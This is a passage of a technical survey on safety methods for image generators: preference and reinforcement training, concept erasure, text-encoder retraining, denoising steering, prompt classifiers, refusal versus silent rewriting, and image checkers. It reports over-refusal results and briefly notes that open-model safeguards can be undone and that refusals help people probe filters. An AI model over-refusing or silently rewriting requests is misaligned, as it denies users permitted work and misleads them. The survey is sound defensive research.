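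**DPO-Kernels** adds a second comparison to the loss. Ordinary DPO compares how likely the two pictures are. Prasad and colleagues also turn the prompt and the pictures into vectors, and reward the model if the preferred picture's vector is closer to the prompt's vector than the rejected picture's is. Their best version measures closeness with a radial basis function:

κ(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2s²)

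With s = 1, two vectors have a closeness of 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3, so nearby examples influence each other strongly and distant ones hardly at all. This is meant to make what the model learns about one prompt carry over to prompts with similar meanings. Prasad and colleagues also replace DPO's penalty for drifting from the frozen copy with one that is more sensitive to changes.

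Ordinary Diffusion-DPO, trained for comparison, reduced the toxicity score to 0.19 on SDXL and 0.17 on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This is nearly two-thirds of the improvement in the table, and the additions account for the rest. The tests, like the dataset, cover only explicit hate. The reasoning behind the extra comparison also seems weaker for safety than for ordinary preferences, because it is unclear why a picture that avoids hate should lie closer to a hateful prompt than one that shows it.

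### Training against a safety reward

DPO learns from pairs of images collected before training begins. As the weights change, the model may start to generate kinds of unsafe images that none of the pairs cover. Reinforcement learning avoids this because it keeps scoring new images from the current model and makes those with high scores, called rewards, more likely.

Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, apply this to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training. The model generates a group of pictures for one prompt, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average:

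advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four pictures for the same prompt receive rewards of 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.30, their advantages are about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training makes the last picture more likely and the first two less likely. Because the advantages depend only on differences within a group, a prompt with unusually high or variable rewards can't dominate the training.

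The reward is the similarity between the picture and the prompt, according to a model related to CLIP. For a prompt that asks for nudity, this would reward nudity. Kumar and colleagues therefore average the vectors of some safe descriptions and some unsafe ones, and use the difference as a safety direction v. If a prompt's vector z lies on the unsafe side, they shift it before calculating the reward:

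z′ = (z + 0.5v) / ‖z + 0.5v‖

The image that best matches the shifted prompt, ideally the same scene with the people clothed, then receives the highest reward. The method needs prompts but no training images or specially trained safety detector.

The paper's abstract reports that the share of inappropriate pictures on I2P fell from 48.9% to 18.1% and that the number of exposed body parts NudeNet detected fell from 646 to 15, but no single model achieved both results. The main version reached 18.1% with 31 detections. A variant reached 15 detections, but 33.4% of its pictures were inappropriate.

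The main version is still a clear improvement, and neither detector supplied the reward, so training did not directly reward the model for exploiting their mistakes. The unsafe training prompts concerned only nudity, yet the share of images flagged on violent prompts also fell, from 46.3% to 17.3%. The model's score on a test of counting, colours and positions rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, although it had been trained on similar prompts. Its FID worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated images, which differ from the real photographs used in the FID test, and argue that it doesn't mean the images look worse. That may be partly right, but human ratings are needed to confirm the claim that the method preserves quality.

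A badly chosen reward can damage image quality much more. In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues rewarded the model only for failing to match unsafe prompts. The average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.02, but the FID rose from 91 to 167, because an unrecognisable picture also fails to match the prompt. The shifted-prompt reward lowered the unsafe score to 0.002 with an FID of 99.

**Training a controller.** *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* leaves the generator's weights frozen and trains a small network that intervenes while the picture forms. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the network acts at every fifth of the 50 denoising steps. A detector estimates how unsafe the finished picture would be, and the network chooses a strength a between 0 and 1:

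new noise estimate = usual estimate − κ × a × d

Here κ is a fixed scale, and d contains only those parts of the estimate where the prompt and an unsafe concept push in the same direction. The network receives a reward each time the unsafe score falls, and a penalty for strong interventions and for moving far from the original picture. At the end, it receives a reward for a safe, attractive picture that matches the prompt. Training with only the final reward raised the IP on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.31, presumably because the network could no longer learn which interventions had helped.

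The full method reduced the IP on ordinary I2P prompts from 0.41 to 0.21 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 0.42 to 0.19 on version 2.0 and from 0.44 to 0.23 on version 3. SAFREE, which needs no training, reached 0.21, 0.20 and 0.23, so the two are practically tied. The learned controller had a slightly better FID on all three models and did better on adversarial prompts. As with other steering methods, anyone running an open model can easily leave the controller out.

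For CSAM, reinforcement learning faces the same legal obstacle as preference pairs, because the model would have to generate such pictures during training.

### Older and newer generators

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 (2022). AlignGuard, T2I-SPO and DPO-Kernels also include results on SDXL (2023). The newest generator in these safety experiments is Stable Diffusion 3 (2024), but the researchers trained a controller for it and left the model itself unchanged. None of the experiments used FLUX.2 or a generator built into a chatbot.

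The DPO formulas should carry over to newer types of model. FLUX.2 learns a direction between noise and picture instead of the noise, and Fu and colleagues note that the DPO loss works the same way with that target. They used it to improve picture quality on Ovis-U1, a newer model that generates and edits images. DPO may be even easier to apply to an autoregressive generator, because it assigns a probability to each piece of its output, as a language model does, and developers could use the original form of DPO. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) applies preference-based removal to another newer type of model, trained to produce a picture in only a few steps.

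These results may not carry over to newer models. AlignGuard's effect on image quality varied even between two older models, with FID rising by 1.2 points on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and by 6.3 on SDXL, where training took about nine times as long. FLUX.2 [dev] is much larger than either. Newer models also follow harmful prompts more accurately, so safety training has to suppress more.

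## Removing concepts, retraining the text encoder and steering generation

Preference training needs pairs of pictures, which are costly and sometimes illegal to make. Developers have three main alternatives. They can erase a concept from the image network by name, retrain the text encoder to encode unsafe prompts as safe ones, or steer each denoising step without changing the weights. All three began with diffusion models, and autoregressive generators need a different approach.

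### Erasing a concept by name

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which needs only the concept's name, such as "nudity". It relies on the same difference as ordinary guidance, between the noise estimate with a prompt and the estimate without one. For the prompt "nudity", that difference is roughly what the concept adds to the picture. ESD trains the model to go the other way:

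target = ε̂_ref(xₜ) − η [ε̂_ref(xₜ, c) − ε̂_ref(xₜ)]

Here c is the concept, ε̂_ref is the estimate of a frozen copy of the model, and η sets the strength. With η = 0, the target is the estimate for an empty prompt, as if the user had never typed "nudity". Higher values move the target further from the estimate for "nudity". Suppose the copy estimates, for one cell of the noisy grid, 0.50 without a prompt and 0.70 with "nudity". The target is then 0.30 for η = 1 and −0.10 for η = 3.

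Each training step has three parts:

1. The model in training partly denoises a random grid with the prompt "nudity".
2. The frozen copy estimates the remaining noise twice, with and without the prompt.
3. Training moves the model's own estimate for "nudity" closer to the target.

Training ends after 1,000 such steps. The ESD-x version changes only the cross-attention layers, so it mainly affects prompts that name the concept. This makes it suitable for removing an artist's style. ESD-u changes the other layers and works whatever the prompt says, so it is suitable for removing nudity.

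On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found exposed body parts in 796 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures, and in 134 after the model was edited with ESD-u. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered its training data, produced 417 such pictures. Strengthening the erasure by raising η from 1 to 3 and then 10 increased the share of nudity removed from 83% to 88% and 92%, but a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34%. Broad concepts were also hard to erase completely, and erasing "church" sometimes removed the crosses but left the building.

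ESD does much worse on harm in general. Poppi and colleagues found that it lowered the share of flagged I2P pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.4 only from 38.1% to 37.0%. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ESD a list of 20 harmful terms on version 1.5 and measured almost no change. Liu and colleagues had obtained a much larger improvement with seven category names, so ESD's results depend on the set-up. A likely reason for the weak results is that "nudity" has a recognisable look that training can reverse, while a list running from hate to theft does not.

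### Editing many concepts at once

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) replaces training with a calculation. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only the matrices that turn encoded words into the inputs of cross-attention. They choose a stand-in for each erased concept, then find the new matrix W′ that minimises

Σ ‖W′cᵢ − Wcᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖W′cⱼ − Wcⱼ‖²

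The first sum covers the concepts to erase. It makes the encoding cᵢ of an artist's name, for example, produce what the stand-in cᵢ* ("art") produced under the old matrix W. For nudity, the stand-in is an empty prompt. The second sum covers the concepts to keep, whose outputs should stay the same. The problem has an exact solution, and the edit takes less than a minute.

The team erased growing numbers of artists from a list of 1,000, kept the rest, and measured quality on everyday captions.

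| Artists erased | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| 100 | 15.1 | 30.1 |
| 500 | 72.4 | 21.1 |
| 1,000 | 85.5 | 16.8 |

The formula may explain why quality collapses. Multiplying by a matrix is linear, so changing the output for one word also changes it for every word with an overlapping encoding. If half of the encoding for "scalpel" pointed in the same direction as "knife", erasing "knife" would shift about half of what "scalpel" contributes, unless "scalpel" was on the keep list. Hundreds of erased concepts overlap with much of the vocabulary, and no keep list covers all of it. In the extreme case, where "art" is the stand-in for every erased concept and the keep list is empty, the solution turns every word into some multiple of "art". Something similar probably happened when Liu and colleagues applied UCE to 723 harmful concepts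 and the model stopped drawing what harmless prompts described.

Fine-tuning also has problems when there are many concepts to remove. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that a model trained on one concept after another tends to forget what it learned earlier, while training on all of them together makes the changes interfere with each other. Their method, MACE (Mass Concept Erasure), uses a separate LoRA for each concept and works in three stages.

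The first stage of MACE changes how the model processes the words around the concept. The text encoder mixes each word's meaning into the encodings of other words in the prompt, so removing the concept's own encoding isn't enough. When Lu and colleagues replaced the encoding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still generated a puppy. To erase "airplane", MACE therefore edits the cross-attention matrices so that the model processes the other words as it would if the prompt said "sky" instead.

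The second stage trains the LoRA. Stable Diffusion generates eight images of the concept, a segmentation tool outlines the object in each, and training weakens the attention between the concept's name and the outlined area. Training concentrates on later denoising steps because the early ones determine only the general layout. Changing the early steps to remove the actor Paul Walker could also affect other celebrities named Paul.

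In the third stage, MACE merges the LoRAs by solving for one matrix that reproduces each LoRA's output on its own concept and the original model's output on ordinary text. Simply averaging 100 LoRAs would leave each at a hundredth of its strength. MACE's method worked for up to 100 concepts, but a single matrix still has to reproduce all these outputs at once, so the limit that UCE ran into probably still exists at a higher number of concepts.

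These methods now serve mostly as baselines. *Empty SPACE* (2026) and *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) refine UCE's calculation, and *Empty SPACE* produces a sparse matrix, in which many entries are zero. Newer generators required larger changes. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) describes ESD as incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching, the family of methods that includes FLUX.2's rectified flow. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) are designed for flow-matching models, and *Mosaic* (2026) addresses prompts that combine several erased concepts. Interference remains an open problem and is the focus of *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (October 2026).

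### Retraining the text encoder

ShieldCLIP, which Poppi and colleagues released in September 2026, retrains the text encoder and leaves the image network frozen. After retraining, a caption about two men fighting in a street gets nearly the same encoding as one about two men talking there, so the image network draws them talking.

Training started from 195,000 captioned photographs. A language model rewrote each caption around one of 578 harmful concepts, and an image generator illustrated the result. Many of the results were harmless. A caption about fraud, for instance, can lead to a picture of an ordinary office. Both caption and picture were unsafe in only 52.3% of the generated pairs, so the team labelled the two separately and trained on each according to its own label. For captions, the main goals are:

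- unsafe caption u, rewritten from safe caption t: raise cos(T(u), T₀(t))
- safe caption t: raise cos(T(t), T₀(t))

T is the encoder in training, T₀ is a frozen copy, and the cosine measures how closely two encodings point in the same direction. Training moves the encodings of unsafe captions towards those of their safe originals and keeps the encodings of safe captions where they are. Further terms pull matching captions and pictures closer together than mismatched ones. Without these terms, the FID rose to 80 and the pictures barely matched their prompts.

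Harmful output on I2P fell from 38.1% to 3.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 33.6% to 4.6% on SDXL. The data and the training method both contributed. Safe-CLIP, the team's earlier encoder, had reached 21.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training it on the new data lowered this to 8.1%, and using the new method on the old data gave 7.4%. The FID on everyday captions rose from 14.7 to 17.8. Stronger redirection of unsafe captions reduced harm slightly further but made the FID worse.

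Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, don't give unsafe prompts a safe destination at all. Their loss is

L = (distance that safe prompts move) − 0.2 × (change in direction of unsafe prompts)

The second term is largest when an unsafe prompt's new encoding is at a right angle to the old one. It uses direction because changing an encoding's direction reduces nudity more than changing its length. Rotating the encodings of unsafe prompts by a fixed amount removed 99.3% of exposed body parts, while lengthening them by the same amount removed 35.7%. Training used 30,000 safe prompts, 30,000 unsafe prompts and no images.

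On 229 unsafe I2P prompts, SafeText removed 99.0% of the exposed body parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and 90.2% from SDXL's. It also changed harmless pictures less than the alternatives did. Its pictures from everyday captions differed from the original model's by 0.22 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference where 0 means identical, compared with 0.50 for ESD and 0.52 for MACE. These results cover only nudity, and the removal rate doesn't measure what replaced it, so an unrecognisable picture would also count as a successful removal.

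### Steering each denoising step

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the 2023 method by Schramowski and colleagues, changes no weights. To the two noise estimates of ordinary guidance, it adds a third, for a text S that lists unsafe terms, and subtracts its influence. In simplified form:

estimate = ε̂(xₜ) + s [(ε̂(xₜ, p) − ε̂(xₜ)) − μ (ε̂(xₜ, S) − ε̂(xₜ))]

The first difference pulls the picture towards the prompt p, and the second pushes it away from the unsafe terms. The guidance scale is s, and μ sets the strength of the push. SLD sets μ to zero in parts of the grid where the prompt isn't leading towards unsafe content.

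The standard list has 20 terms from all seven categories, on the assumption that a longer list protects against more. Xiang and colleagues tested this assumption with 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. The table shows the share of harmful pictures.

| SLD steers away from | Sexual prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Violent prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Sexual prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
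| Nothing | 67.2% | 52.8% | 51.0% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% | 7.8% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% | 40.4% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% | 50.2% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% |

Adding the other six categories undid most of the protection against sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.5. SLD turns the whole list into a single direction, and the categories partly cancel out. For example, if the push away from sexual content is (1, 0) and the push away from hate is (−0.6, 0.8), their average is (0.2, 0.4), which keeps a fifth of the original push away from sexual content. The apparent rise to 72.4% when steering away from hate alone is small enough to be partly chance, and it didn't recur on Stable Diffusion 3, although the weakening from combining categories did. The size of that weakening depends on how the list is worded, since a more detailed list of 42 terms lowered the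 48.8% to 25.8%.

CASG, the remedy Xiang and colleagues propose, calculates a separate direction for each category. At every step, it finds the category whose direction is closest to the prompt's and steers away from only that one. On prompts from T2VSafetyBench, a test set written for video generators, adding CASG to SLD lowered the share of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8%. On I2P, the drop was smaller, from 12.7% to 10.2%. FID stayed the same, but generating a picture took 10.3 seconds instead of 4.0, because each category needs its own noise estimate. Asking GPT-4o to choose the category in advance was less reliable, and on one of three prompt sets it did worse than ordinary SLD. CASG could still perform poorly on a scene that is both sexual and violent, since it can steer away from only one category at a time.

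CASG also works with SAFREE, a newer steering method that removes unsafe directions from the encoded prompt. Adding CASG to SAFREE took less than a tenth of a second of extra time, but it reduced the share of harmful outputs on T2VSafetyBench only from 41.5% to 37.5%.

### Autoregressive generators

An autoregressive generator builds a picture from visual tokens, so it has no noise estimate to retrain or steer. Each token stands for an entry in a codebook, a fixed list of vectors that describe small patches of an image. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) edits the codebook.

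The model first draws pictures from risky prompts and judges which of them are harmful, which is possible because the same model can also interpret images. It rewrites the prompts behind the harmful ones to make them safe, and draws those too. Subtracting the codebook vectors used for the safe pictures from those used for the harmful ones, then averaging over many pairs, leaves mostly what the harmful pictures have in common. A standard decomposition extracts the main directions of that difference, and the method removes them from every codebook entry w:

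w′ = w − λPw

P picks out the part of w that lies along the harmful directions, and λ sets how much of it to remove. If the harmful direction is (1, 0) and λ = 1, the entry (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

This also removes useful detail, and CLIPScore on harmless captions fell from 30.5 to 26.1. A second stage therefore fine-tunes the codebook on safe pictures, allowing only changes that don't restore the harmful directions. This raised the score to 30.2. The two stages repeat with more pairs, and the benefit levels off after about three rounds.

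On Janus-Pro 1B, a small open model, the flagged share of I2P pictures fell from 12% to 4% for sexual prompts, from 39% to 21% for violent ones and from 53% to 32% for shocking ones. Five other models, including a larger Janus-Pro, improved by similar amounts. The gains are clear but much smaller than ShieldCLIP's on diffusion models, possibly because violence often depends on how patches fit together, while the codebook describes each patch separately. The training data also leaves out any harm that the model fails to detect.

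Some older methods may also carry over. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE's calculation works on any generator with suitable cross-attention layers, whereas MACE depends on denoising steps and can't be used on autoregressive models.

### How the approaches compare

| Method | Concepts covered | Extra work per picture | How to undo it with the weights in hand | What the model draws instead |
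|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Best for one clear concept | None | Train further or use the original model | Whatever the training leads to |
| UCE and MACE | About 100 | None | Train further or use the original model | A chosen stand-in or a more general subject |
| ShieldCLIP | Trained on 578 | None | Put the original text encoder back | A safe version of the scene |
| SafeText | Nudity | None | Put the original text encoder back | Unspecified |
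| SLD | Any list, but categories can conflict | One more noise estimate per step | Switch it off | A similar scene, steered away from the listed terms |
| Safe codebook | Seven categories | None | Put the original codebook back | A picture built from altered patches |

Poppi and colleagues ran several of these methods on the same I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of images flagged was 24.3% with UCE, 11.8% with a strong setting of SLD and 11.4% with AlignGuard, the preference-trained model. Two retrained text encoders, ShieldCLIP and DES, had the lowest shares, at 3.5% and 3.9%. On SDXL, UCE raised the share from 33.6% to 38.8%. Retraining the encoder has given the best results so far for broad coverage of harm on these older models, and it doesn't increase the time needed to generate each image.

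Retraining the text encoder is also among the easiest safeguards to undo. The original encoder for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is public, so a user can swap it back in without any training. Erasing a concept from the image network is harder to reverse, though unusual prompts can sometimes bring the concept back. This advantage exists only if the developer edits the model before releasing it, because otherwise anyone can download the unedited version. A company that keeps its weights private can choose between the two methods based only on safety and quality.

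The replacement picture matters most to people who didn't intend to ask for anything harmful. *All but One* (2023) reports that ESD tends to replace an erased concept with something unrelated, so a user whose innocent prompt touches on it may get a useless picture. UCE lets the developer choose the replacement, but uses the same one in every context. ShieldCLIP learns a replacement from each caption's safe original, so it can keep more of the scene. In the ShieldCLIP team's human comparisons, annotators also preferred its pictures to AlignGuard's for preserving the prompt's content.

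UCE and SafeText have a further advantage in preventing CSAM. They work from text alone, so a developer could apply them without generating the illegal images that preference training and MACE would require.

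## Checking, refusing and rewriting requests

A company that runs a generator as a service can also act on a request before the model generates an image. It can allow the request, block it, refuse with an explanation, ask what the user means, or rewrite it.

### Word lists and trained classifiers

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. It is fast, and staff can see why it blocked a prompt. But it matches spelling rather than meaning, so it misses synonyms and paraphrases. If it also matches parts of words, a ban on "kill" will block "skill".

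A word list did well in a test by Zhang and colleagues. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced harmful images for 79.0% of their risky prompts without a filter, 11.9% with a word list and 17.0% with a trained text classifier. The comparison favors the list, because the team wrote it for the categories in the test after finding that existing lists covered too little. They had also reworded the prompts to make the harmful content clear, which helps any text filter. The test contained no harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would have received the best possible score, 0%.

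A classifier trained on labelled prompts scores each new prompt, so it can catch wording that nobody listed, but it still depends on its training examples. In the same test, the classifier reduced the harmful share for company logos only from 73.7% to 62.7%. *InGuard* notes that developers often build these classifiers on a small text encoder separate from the generator's own, so the two may interpret a prompt differently.

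Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested an open classifier of this kind, NSFW-T, on 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts. It caught 71.6% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's Moderation API caught only 30.0% of the harmful prompts but flagged just 0.2% of the harmless ones. The API probably missed so many partly because the test included logos and political figures, which it was not designed to flag. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, NSFW-T would catch 72 of them and block about 1,540 harmless requests, while the Moderation API would catch 30 and block about 20 harmless requests.

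Kim and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 rewrite the prompts in five English dialects. NSFW-T's false positive rate rose to 32.4% for African American Vernacular English and 43.8% for Chicano English, but fell for Jamaican English. The score for a harmless description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it rose from 0.07 to 0.69, above the blocking threshold of 0.5. Typing errors that changed the prompts' encodings by the same amount had almost no effect, so the classifier was reacting to the dialect itself.

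Adding a small share of dialect prompts to the training data may fix this. When the team trained a similar classifier on standard English alone, its false positive rate on the dialects differed from its rate on standard English by 11.5 percentage points on average. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the gap almost disappeared. However, native speakers neither wrote nor checked the dialect prompts, so the result needs to be confirmed on real requests.

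### Comparing a prompt with unsafe concepts

*Latent Guard* keeps the idea of a list but compares meanings instead of letters. It works in three steps:

1. The generator's own text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which it has to do anyway to draw a picture.
2. For each concept on the list, a small added layer gives more weight to the related parts of the prompt. For the concept "murder" and the prompt "a man gets murdered", most of the weight should go to the last word.
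3. The filter compares the result with the concept's own vector and blocks the prompt if the two are closer than a set threshold.

Training pairs each unsafe prompt with a safe one that differs as little as possible, such as "a man gets kissed" for a prompt about a man being murdered. The layer learns to place the unsafe prompt near "murder" and the safe one far away. Since both prompts are about a man, only the verb can separate them. When the safe prompts were left out of training, the filter's chance of ranking a random unsafe prompt with a synonym above a random safe one fell from 91% to 61%. Guessing would give 50%.

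The table gives the share of prompts that each filter classified correctly. Half of the prompts in every column were harmless.

| Filter | Concept named outright | Concept replaced by a synonym | Concept deliberately disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Language model | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |

The harmless prompts are the same in all three columns, so any change in accuracy comes from the harmful half. The word list's accuracy fell by 25.6 points with synonyms, which means its recall fell by 51 points, while Latent Guard's recall fell by only 8.

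An operator can add a concept, such as the name of a newly elected president, to Latent Guard's list without retraining the model. Latent Guard was nearly as accurate on 145 concepts that were absent from its training data as on the concepts it was trained on. Checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes about a millisecond.

Latent Guard did much worse in the test by Kim and colleagues, where it caught 37.3% of the harmful prompts and flagged 3.8% of the harmless ones. They used its default threshold, whereas *Latent Guard* had tuned the threshold separately for each outside dataset. Some of the subjects in their test may also have been missing from the method's list of concepts. The list matters, since removing half of the concepts lowered accuracy on the Unsafe Diffusion prompts from 79.4% to 60.0%. The method probably also misses hateful combinations of things that are harmless on their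 own.

### Checking a prompt against the written policy

A language model can read the provider's policy along with the prompt and judge whether the request breaks it, using context to interpret suspicious words. Staff can change the rules by editing the policy instead of labelling new examples.

The language model in the table had seven billion parameters and took 0.38 seconds per prompt, hundreds of times as long as Latent Guard. Today's models are far more capable, so its accuracy is little evidence of how well current systems perform. OpenAI seems to have moved toward checking requests with language models during 2026. Its April system card describes safety classifiers that check requests before generation, while the September card describes policy checks by a language model. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the two.

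Some harm is easier to recognise in the request than in the picture. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of harmless prompts that filters tend to refuse, notes that a picture that violates privacy or discriminates against a group may look harmless without its prompt. A ban on imitating living artists, such as the one OpenAI applied to 4o image generation, is also easier to enforce when the user has typed the artist's name. But many I2P prompts look innocent and still lead to harmful pictures, so a service has to check the finished image too.

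### Refusing, asking and rewriting

OpenAI's March 2025 design for 4o image generation sent requests through a chat model before they reached the image generator. The chat model could refuse to call the image tool, based on its safety training. If it did call the tool, separate classifiers could still block the prompt, and further checks examined the finished image.

OpenAI tested the chat model's refusals on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards. The refusals reduced the share with an unsafe result from 4.5% to 2.9%, but raised the share of wrongly refused requests from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble real use, they changed both shares by only 0.3 points, so they seem to matter mostly for borderline requests.

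A chat model can also ask what an image is for. A picture of an injured cyclist might be for a first-aid course, and one question could establish that, although the user may not answer honestly. OpenAI's first Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, listed clarifying questions among the default behaviours, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. But the system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't mention asking as a safeguard.

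Rewriting the request into a safe one is more common. The open model *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) uses a language model to make prompts clearer and remove unsafe content from them. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) gives the rewriting model different instructions for each kind of risk. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* changes the words that a classifier flags or adds a learned safe ending, and needs no language model for this step.

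Rewriting can easily change the meaning of a prompt. Cheng and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite harmless prompts that image services tend to refuse. For prompts that touched on illegal activities, rewriting cut DALL·E 3's refusal rate in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, compared with 66% for prompts related to sexual content.

### Thinking mode and safe completions

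The thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) builds rewriting into the model's training. OpenAI tested it with 3,112 prompts written to produce violations. Before any filtering, 685 of 3,112 images (22.0%) violated policy in instant mode, compared with 464 of 6,944 (6.7%) in thinking mode, with repeated runs of the same prompts.

OpenAI credits safe completions, a training method that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, developed for text. Earlier training taught a model to either comply or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three responses: answering fully, giving only the safe part of an answer, or refusing with a reason and an alternative. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer the reward

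r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a fully harmful answer has h = 0.9 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe alternative has h = 0.6 and s = 1 (these numbers are invented). The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the safe alternative. For a request to draw a bloody street fight, that might be the same two men arguing.

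Yuan and colleagues compared two text models that differed only in whether they had safe-completion training. The model with it was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. OpenAI has published no such comparison for images. Thinking mode also reasons before it generates an image, which may itself explain some of the drop. On its Alignment Blog, OpenAI reports that GPT-5 Thinking followed the Model Spec in 89% of text tests, compared with 82% for GPT-5 Instant.

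The image test also counted only violations, so a picture that ignored the request would have passed. The drop from 22.0% to 6.7% therefore doesn't measure how often users received something they could use. After filtering, the two modes were almost equally safe, at 99.1% and 99.2%. The main benefit of safe completions may be that more people get a picture instead of being blocked, provided the picture is still useful.

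### Judging a photo and an instruction together

Uploaded photos need their own checks because some are unacceptable whatever the user wants to do with them. OpenAI compares every upload with known child sexual abuse material. It rejects and reports confirmed matches and bans the account.

In other cases, the photo and the instruction are each harmless and only the combination is a problem. For example, adding handcuffs to a snapshot of a neighbour is likely to hurt someone, but brightening the snapshot or adding handcuffs to a cartoon burglar is not. To prevent the harmful edit, a check of the photo alone would have to block every edit of the neighbour's picture, and a check of the instruction alone would have to refuse handcuffs for the cartoon too.

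When OpenAI launched 4o image generation, the service refused to edit any uploaded photo that seemed to show a real child. The rule applied only to photos, and a classifier labelled each upload to enforce it. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the photorealistic children, but 20% of the images it labelled as photorealistic children were something else. This cautious rule also prevented parents from making simple edits to family photos, such as brightening them.

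The ChatGPT Images 2.5 system card (September 2026) lists "combined analysis of input images and prompts" as a safeguard against malicious edits. OpenAI says it trained the monitoring model to reason about the prompt's intent as well as the content policies. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmful edits the combined check catches. The closest published result groups image-based requests with religious satire, attempts to defeat the safeguards and other rare cases.

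### Silent rewriting or open refusal

A provider that rewrites an unsafe request also has to decide whether to tell the user. Silent rewriting is convenient for people who never wanted anything harmful, such as someone whose innocent prompt might have produced a nude and who gets a clothed figure instead. But a history teacher who asks for a battlefield and gets a quiet meadow may conclude that the model draws badly and try again several times. If the provider refused and explained the problem, the teacher could explain the purpose or look elsewhere.

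Silent rewriting is also less honest, because the user believes the picture shows what they asked for. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) said that users could always get a transparent experience in its consumer products. The Images 2.0 system card doesn't say whether thinking mode tells users when it has changed a request. The text version of safe completions rewards openness, since its helpfulness score gives credit for clear, well-reasoned refusals.

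The best argument for changing a request without telling the user is that open refusals help people probe the system. Each refusal confirms that a check caught the request, and a detailed reason narrows down which part to change. However, silence hides less than it seems to, because the picture shows how far the system followed the request. Kim and colleagues also mention that researchers have worked out how DALL·E's filters are layered by using the service from outside. If ordinary users keep retrying because nobody told them about the change, the provider will find it harder to spot people trying to defeat its safeguards.

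For most requests, drawing a safe version and adding a sentence about what changed seems better than silence or a bare refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a similar approach with text models, keeping the refusal but adding an explanation and a constructive alternative. If the request itself shows an intent to abuse someone, an alternative picture would serve no legitimate purpose, so the provider can refuse openly without saying which part of the request triggered the check.

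## Checking images, and what the layers catch together

Most services check the finished image before showing it, and run similar checks on uploaded photos. The simplest checks compare an image with a fixed list of concepts. Others search for copies of known abuse images, and the newest have a language model examine the picture and apply a written policy.

### Fixed concepts and visible body parts

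Early Stable Diffusion releases came with a safety checker from CompVis, the Munich research group that helped create the model. The checker uses CLIP and stores one vector for each concept on a fixed list. It works in three steps:

1. CLIP turns the finished picture into a vector.
2. The checker calculates the cosine between that vector and each stored one.
3. If any cosine exceeds the threshold for its concept, the user gets a black picture.

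If a concept has a hypothetical threshold of 0.20 and a picture scores 0.23 for it, the checker withholds the picture even if it scores low on every other concept.

This takes very little computing, but the list covers only sexual content, so a picture of a stabbing passes. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* is nearly empty. It lists CLIP as the parent model and detecting explicit images as the purpose, but has "More information needed" where the description should be, so developers had to find out for themselves what the checker covered.

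A nudity detector such as NudeNet locates particular body parts in a picture and labels each one as exposed or covered. The operator decides which findings should block a picture, so a beach service could allow bare stomachs while a school forbids them. Staff can also use the findings to see why the detector flagged a picture. But the detector can't tell a medical illustration from pornography.

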